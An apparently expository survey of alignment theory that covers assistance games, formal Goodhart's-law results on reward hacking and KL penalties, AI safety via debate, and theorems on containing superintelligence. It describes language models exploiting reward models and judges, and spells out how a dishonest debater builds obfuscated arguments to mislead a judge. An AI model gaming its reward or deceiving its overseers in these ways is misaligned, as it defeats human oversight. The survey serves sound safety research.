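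Whether anyone can build capable systems with the right kind of uncertainty is a separate question. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to do it with modern training methods, and Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since trained assistants in a version of Minecraft, where they help a simulated human build a structure without seeing the plan. The assistants faced about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier work on assistance games had considered only a few. The best assistant did about 27 percent of the building and reduced the number of actions the human needed to take. This is evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals, but the experiment didn't test whether the assistants would let anyone switch them off.

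## Goodhart's law: when pursuing a proxy destroys the goal

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much people would lose if a machine pursued a close substitute for what they want. A measurable substitute is called a proxy. Test scores, for example, are a proxy for education. The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular rewording says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

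AI safety researchers often make the stronger claim that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough will ruin the true goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes Russell's version, in which a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. This may be very bad if people care about one of those other variables. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization leads language models to produce unusual outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

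Formal versions of Goodhart's law differ in what is wrong with the proxy. It may leave out part of the goal, rank some pair of behaviors wrongly, or contain random error. Each version holds under different conditions and predicts a different kind of damage.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that a person values. The robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources prevent it from raising them all at once. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward its score.

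Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. A robot that maximizes revenue plus quality may first raise the total to 20, with every attribute at 5. But it ends with revenue and quality at 7.07 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

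Utility can fall without limit only if an attribute the proxy omits can become extremely bad. Neth gives a simpler example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where value is x + y and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes only happiness drives beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness and total value are both 4.25. If it is −1,000, happiness rises only to 4.32, and total value falls to about −996.

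Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every incomplete proxy if the minimum is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or pushes utility below any given level. Diminishing returns can make this condition hold. Without compactness, an incomplete proxy may be harmless. For example, suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y. An agent that maximizes only y raises utility by 1 with each unit it moves from x to y.

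Neth objects that compactness is too weak and too strong to explain the problem. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low. For example, if the minimum is 0, an agent that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 raises the total from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

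He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. It holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it shows that a critic of a particular proxy has to establish that the neglected attribute competes for the same resources and that losing it would outweigh the gains.

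Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by holding fixed the attributes that the proxy leaves out or updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, so they may not know what to hold fixed or when to update.

### Small errors in a complete objective

A proxy that includes every attribute that matters can still fail, because an agent can trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives enough weight to the number of meals, it sacrifices satisfaction completely.

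They also prove that an agent can agree with people about almost every outcome and still bring about the worst one. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, and one of the four settings causes a crash. An agent could value the three safe settings exactly as people do but value the crash most, and a strong optimizer with those values would choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent that is wrong about only one of them agrees with people on about 99.9 percent of the settings.

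This supports Yudkowsky's worry that a nearly correct description of human values might not deliver nearly all of the value. But Cross and colleagues concede that they prove only that such value functions exist, and they call one of their constructions "not particularly natural". As with schemers, proving existence does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural error, in which the proxy gives a small reward for something that is useful only as a step toward the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get there again. Pursuing the goal therefore yields an average of about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step for staying at the intermediate stage, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays there forever.

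*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless designers specify the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. In this model, a suitable proxy specified with less information can still improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a policy's proxy score can never lower its true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

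Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's plan is a list of rooms to clean. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less.

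The first proxy is also hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable when all policies are allowed. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and that neither it nor the true reward gives every policy the same value. Then one policy is best on both measures, and another is worst on both. An agent can achieve any value in between by choosing randomly between these two policies at the start. For any third policy, one mixture of the two matches its true reward and one matches its proxy score. If those mixtures differed, a mixture between them would beat the third policy on one measure and lose to it on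 the other, so the proxy would be hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only other unhackable proxies give every policy the same value.

This version of the proof requires an agent that remembers its initial random choice. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents without memory, and to agents restricted to nearly optimal policies. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist if there are finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this last theorem needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case. It also showed that the guarantee doesn't extend to agents whose reward is correct but whose model of the world is wrong.

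Optimizing a hackable proxy does not necessarily ruin the goal. A robot that fully optimizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy still cleans two rooms out of three. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change but scores poorly on dishes. How often a proxy misleads in practice is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

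### When the proxy is value plus error

Another group of models treats a proxy score as the true value plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. An output with a score of t then has an expected true value of t/2, because value and error are interchangeable and each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error instead has nine times the variance of the value, the expected true value is t/10. It still rises with the score, so more optimization always helps in this model.

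The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Suppose each output is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Someone picks at random from the outputs above a minimum score:

| Minimum score | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 5.00 |
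| 11 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 8.89 |
| 100 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.08 |

Selection helps at first, because worthless outputs rarely reach a score of 11. To reach 1,000, a worthless output needs an error of 1,000 and a good one needs an error of 990. These errors are almost equally likely, so a score that high is almost no evidence of value. If the error were standard normal instead, an error of 10 would be more than 10⁶⁵ times as likely as an error of 20, so nearly every output that scored above 20 would be good.

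Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value returns to its ordinary average as the minimum score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since the expected outcome is the same as picking at random.

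In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that a heavy-tailed error can even make the proxy negatively correlated with the goal among the highest scores. In the example, errors above x average 1.5x. Worthless outputs need an error of at least 100 to score 100 or more, so those that do score 150 on average. Good outputs have a true value of 10 and need an error of only 90, so those that reach 100 average 10 + 1.5 × 90 = 145.

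### Penalizing distance from a base model

Developers often train language models to score highly on a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people will like. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they penalize the language model for moving away from its original version, the base model. The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the trained model than under the base model.

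Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the base model can't guarantee safety if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target average reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. Suppose rewards above x have probability 1/x³ under the base model, so the chance of a reward above 10,000 is one in a trillion. A new policy produces outputs with rewards that high one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is about 0.02. If it instead produces rewards above one million one time in 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If these extreme rewards come from errors, the new policy is no more useful than the base model.

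With light-tailed rewards, extreme outputs are so rare in the base model that making them more common requires too much divergence from that model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the best policy's value grows without limit as the penalty on divergence weakens. They don't claim that training will find the bad policies in the heavy-tailed case, but they consider a bad outcome likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level.

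*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare outputs than KL divergence does. Between the example's two policies, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from about 14 to 18, while the KL divergence shrinks. The paper proves that this penalty prevents unlimited reward inflation for some heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as the one in the example.

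Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and had Starling score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the best of these in 1% of its outputs, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But these tests measured the reward, which only suggests how the error behaves, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

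### When the error depends on the value

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing small reward models too hard made the true results worse. If errors were light-tailed and independent of value, harder optimization should have kept helping. Kwa and colleagues think it didn't because error and value are not independent. Outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike.

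A small example of theirs shows why light tails aren't enough. Value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. To score 20 without any error, an output needs a value 20 standard deviations above average. An output worth 1 needs an error of 19, which is only 9.5 standard deviations. Nearly all outputs with very high scores are therefore mediocre, and their expected value approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but mediocre outputs worth close to 1 need the smallest errors and so dominate.)

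El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that pursuing a proxy can do unlimited damage to the goal if the proxy's errors have the heaviest tails on the worst outputs. In a simple simulation, they chose the recommendation algorithm, out of 100,000, that scored highest on a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8 across all the algorithms, but the chosen algorithm scored 986 on that goal, while the best available scored 56,539.

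Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as optimization becomes extreme:

| Outcome | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy disappears |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

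They show that normally distributed value and error give the benign outcome even when the two are correlated, as long as value has the larger variance. They also construct a case in which low-value outputs tend to have larger errors. This case gives the strong outcome, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a large score m, the expected value is about 1/m² for one heavy-tailed error and 1/m⁴ for a lighter-tailed one. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict how much harm to expect.

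The terms "strong" and "weak" are not yet standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) call the law strong when the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among top scores. The example with outputs worth 0 or 10 is strong by that definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's, because the expected value returns to 5, not 0.

### What to measure

To know whether the warning applies to a given system, one would have to measure the average true value of the outputs the optimizer selects, and how that average changes as optimization gets stronger. In the models of value plus error, this is the expected true value of outputs that score above a minimum, for each possible minimum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it is total utility, including utility from the attributes the robot's objective omits, as the robot shifts resources.

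Easier measurements can mislead. A good overall correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to maximize, as the recommendation simulation shows. A fall in correlation can also be a false alarm, because in the benign case correlation among the top scores disappears while the goal keeps improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treating a fall toward zero as a warning, which could raise this false alarm. The paper's other measure, which compares how much the two rewards have risen since training began, is closer to what is needed.

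Researchers have to measure the average at several strengths of optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible curves for true reward as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The right strength may also vary between prompts to the same model, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt.

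All of this requires a more reliable way to judge value than the proxy, such as careful human review of a sample of the highest-scoring outputs. Reviewers can sample only outputs that the current optimizer produces, and a stronger optimizer may reach higher scores. In the heavy-tailed example, reviewers who stopped at a minimum score of 11 would find an expected value of 9.99 out of 10.

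## Debate: a complexity proof and the failure it left out

Human review can catch a bad proxy only if the reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. AI systems will take on work that people can't check unaided, and one proposal for helping reviewers is to have a second AI system argue against the first. A person who wouldn't on their own find the flaw in a long proof might recognize it once the second system points it out.

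*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

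"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and temperatures. If both sides always choose their best argument, a single line of argument is evidence about all the others, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

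### The theorem

Irving and colleagues supported the claim with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

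| Help for the judge | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Is this number prime? |
| One debater offers evidence | NP | Does this number have a factor below some limit? The debater names one, and the judge divides. |
| One claim and one rebuttal | Σ₂P | Is this the best destination? The opponent may name a better one. |
| A debate of polynomial length | PSPACE | Who wins this game of Go, if the number of moves is limited? |

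PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by both debaters produces the right answer.

The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result. Any PSPACE problem can take the form of a game with a polynomial number of moves, followed by a simple check of who won. The first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play this game, and the judge runs the check.

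Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a false one to dispute:

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its halves | True counts | Bob's choice |
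|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge only had to add a few numbers and test one for primality. A debate about the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds, even though no computer could go through that many numbers. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

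### What perfect play requires

To choose the right half, Bob has to know the true counts. Counting is easy up to 16, but up to 2¹⁰⁰ it is about as hard as answering the original question. The theorem removes this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which is its main idealization. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, called the complexity results "analogies only", and left it to experiments to test whether debate works with people, who might cling to what they already believe or lose track of a long argument.

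"AI Safety via Debate" also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly from random pixels, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and they could try out thousands of possible continuations on the judge before each move. These conditions were much closer to the theorem's assumptions than those of a debate in ordinary language would be.

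### The flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string would move, in front of judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired online, did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, to make sure the debate problems were too hard for them. Another person, who didn't see the debate, settled disputes about what a problem's wording meant.

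Dishonest debaters misled the judges in several ways, and the researchers changed the rules in response. To stop evasion, they made each side state a set of claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. Some debaters used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning later, so the researchers let opponents question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to that term. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the debater could replace the teammate.

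They found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which of the many steps is false.

Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the conditional is false. If A is false, the conditional counts as true in formal logic. Either way, exactly one of her two statements is false, and neither debater knows which. She can defend each statement with another pair of the same kind. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 statements and only one of them is false, so she is almost certainly right about whichever one Bob disputes.

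Bob can truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 steps, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two cases apart. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, they found that the judge would often need to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

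As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied. They gave no figures for how often the tactic won and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving and others had already warned that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The debates showed that a dishonest person could create this difficulty on purpose, in ordinary language.

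None of this contradicts the theorem, because the debaters didn't have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can establish an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or so robust that only many flaws would make it fail. Later proofs made both conditions precise.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments that a debater can write out in full. One debater, Alice, writes down every step, the other, Bob, names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find a false step by going through them all. His work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, even if a dishonest Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the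 argument's length.

Obfuscation fails here because Bob can check each step himself. This works only if a complete argument exists that people could verify given enough time, and a debater can produce it. The debaters must also accurately predict what people would say about each step.

Because human raters can disagree, another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75 percent of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75 percent. Small errors in many predictions could add up, so the theorem also requires that changing the raters' probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × ε, for some number K.

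The number of ratings then depends on K and not on the length of the argument. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would still collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

Length is a more basic limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when a version people could check would be too long for the system to write out.

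### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments too long to write out. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, provided she gets its direction right.

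Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75 percent chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75 percent is too low for one of them, she can't expect to profit, because she can't identify the false subclaim either. She gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, for an average of 0.

Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Each probability is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them. But Bob's claim that exactly one is false implies that her conclusion is certainly false.

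The theorem therefore assumes that an honest Alice has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if giving every subclaim at most a probability ε of being wrong gives the conclusion at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. In simple cases, ρ is the number of supporting subclaims divided by the number of errors it would take to overturn the conclusion:

| Support for the conclusion | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
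|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favor | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favor | 1 | 50 |
| A proof that needs all of its 99 steps | 1 | 99 |

Without stability, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice. However, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him from the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find, so developers would have to hope that training produces him another way. The bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

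The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as coauthors found and fixed the error. They and Brown-Cohen then published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and she loses immediately if her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

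Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when most don't. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one even if he picks at random. If each claim rests on 99 others in the same way, for three levels in all, one debate has at least a 1 in 59 chance of catching her. Three hundred debates would catch her more than 99 percent of the time, whereas checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

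Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. They also prove that, for arguments of this form, no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments can use substantially fewer than ρ^d of them, where d is the number of levels. The observation that an argument has to be small or robust came from debates between people in 2020. An earlier proof assumed it, and Li and colleagues prove it as a limit.

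### Which questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is natural when many uncertain pieces of evidence bear on a question, as in empirical science and law, and that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and collapses after one small mistake. Their view is convincing for a question like whether a drug works, if there are dozens of trials. Mathematical proofs usually lack this stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean instead.

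Many practical questions are more like proofs than drug trials, because a single error can change the answer. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate opens with laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions of dollars. One bug can also ruin a program. A debater can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence, such as overlapping software tests, and a true claim needs only one stable argument. But Barnes and Christiano doubted that small or robust arguments could justify many important decisions, and the honest physics arguments they wrote out were long and depended on most of their steps. Whether an AI system's plan is safe may often be this kind of question, since one overlooked consequence can make the plan dangerous.

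### Debates with current models

All these proofs take human judgment as the standard of correctness, and recent experiments give reason to worry about that assumption. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' overall accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, though guessing between the two answers would give 50 percent. Hearing from a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

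Debaters can also exploit the judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 dialogues about detective mysteries with known culprits, using tactics such as anchoring, jargon and excessive length. They found that these tactics could sway human judges. A lie that is easy to refute in principle may still win if the judge doesn't recognize the refutation.

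In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The benefit therefore came from a single critique rather than the step-by-step narrowing that the theorems rely on. Elasky and colleagues note that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones.

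Some evidence also suggests that debate helps during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to satisfy the judge, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When it also faced a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the model reached higher peak accuracy. But without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. The researchers could measure these effects because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which is not true of many of the questions for which people would most need debate.

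## Theorems whose summaries claim more than the proofs

Irving and colleagues warned readers that their complexity results about debate were only analogies. Other theorems have reached the public without such a warning, because most people see only a title, an abstract or a press release.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a theorem about whether software can screen out dangerous programs. The Max Planck Society publicized it in a January 2021 press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) announced a proof that nobody can feasibly build a humanlike mind by training it on examples. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains a theorem about anything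 that keeps a system under control. People still quote the paper's title as a reason to expect capable agents to have a model of the world.

| Subject | Summary | What the proof shows | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines" | No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people | The systems people choose to run are among those nobody can check |
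| Learning | Creating humanlike cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" | No efficient method can learn from examples regardless of where they come from | Human behavior is one of the sources that are hard to learn from |
| Regulation | Every good regulator must be a model of its system | The simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system | Having fixed responses amounts to having a model, and every good regulator has them |

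### Judging every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem, and the containment theorem follows from Turing's result in a few lines.

Suppose a procedure called Harm could always correctly determine whether running a given program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so applying Harm to it would determine whether T stops. No algorithm can do that for every T, so Harm can't exist.

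For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To classify the new program correctly, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

A cautious person doesn't have to settle whether a program is harmful, because she can refuse to run it. Suppose a checker approves a program if it finds a proof within a day that the program is harmless, and rejects it otherwise. If the checker's definition of harm is right, it never approves a harmful program. The theorem implies only that it must reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count those rejections as failures because their definition of containment requires a control strategy that blocks a machine when it would do harm and allows it otherwise.

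Their text makes a narrower claim than the headline. They write that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance of the containment problem", and that in the best case people will have to accept a small error rate. The press release has nearly the same sentence without the word "arbitrary". An earlier version with the same title, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), lacked the passage about error rates, and its abstract called containment impossible, whereas the 2021 abstract refers to "total containment".

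Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that checking only restricted kinds of programs can't help, because a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But not every program in a general-purpose language is hard to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to recognize as harmless.

A better argument starts from the assumption that the machine can run any program it receives. No algorithm can predict the result of such a machine for every input, even if the machine's own code never changes. However, this is equally true of a laptop with unlimited memory, and some safeguards work whatever program is running. In the theorem's model, harm comes from one explicit operation. Deleting that operation makes the machine harmless on every input, although nobody can predict when it will stop. The engineering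 problem is hard because real harm has no single instruction to delete, not because of the theorem.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this point. The busy beaver problem is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. They mention about 40 programs, with only five internal states each, that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that settled all the five-state cases, even though no algorithm can solve the problem for every size.

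#### Machines designed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result but point out that it concerns an *arbitrary* AI system. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify a finished system of unknown design.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If its input has 20 bits, someone could check all 1,048,576 inputs. With 300 bits there are more than 10⁹⁰, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that examines each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default. For example, if a network is supposed to give a probability, the filter can replace any number above 1 with 1. This guarantees that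 no output exceeds 1, even if no one understands how the network works.

Agents are harder to check because they run a network repeatedly, with no fixed end. Melo and colleagues propose a built-in counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues use the word "resolve" in their title, which is too strong. They concede that halting doesn't make a system aligned and that checking it may still be impractical. They also assume that someone has already written a function that correctly judges outputs by human values, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The title of their earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), was more modest.

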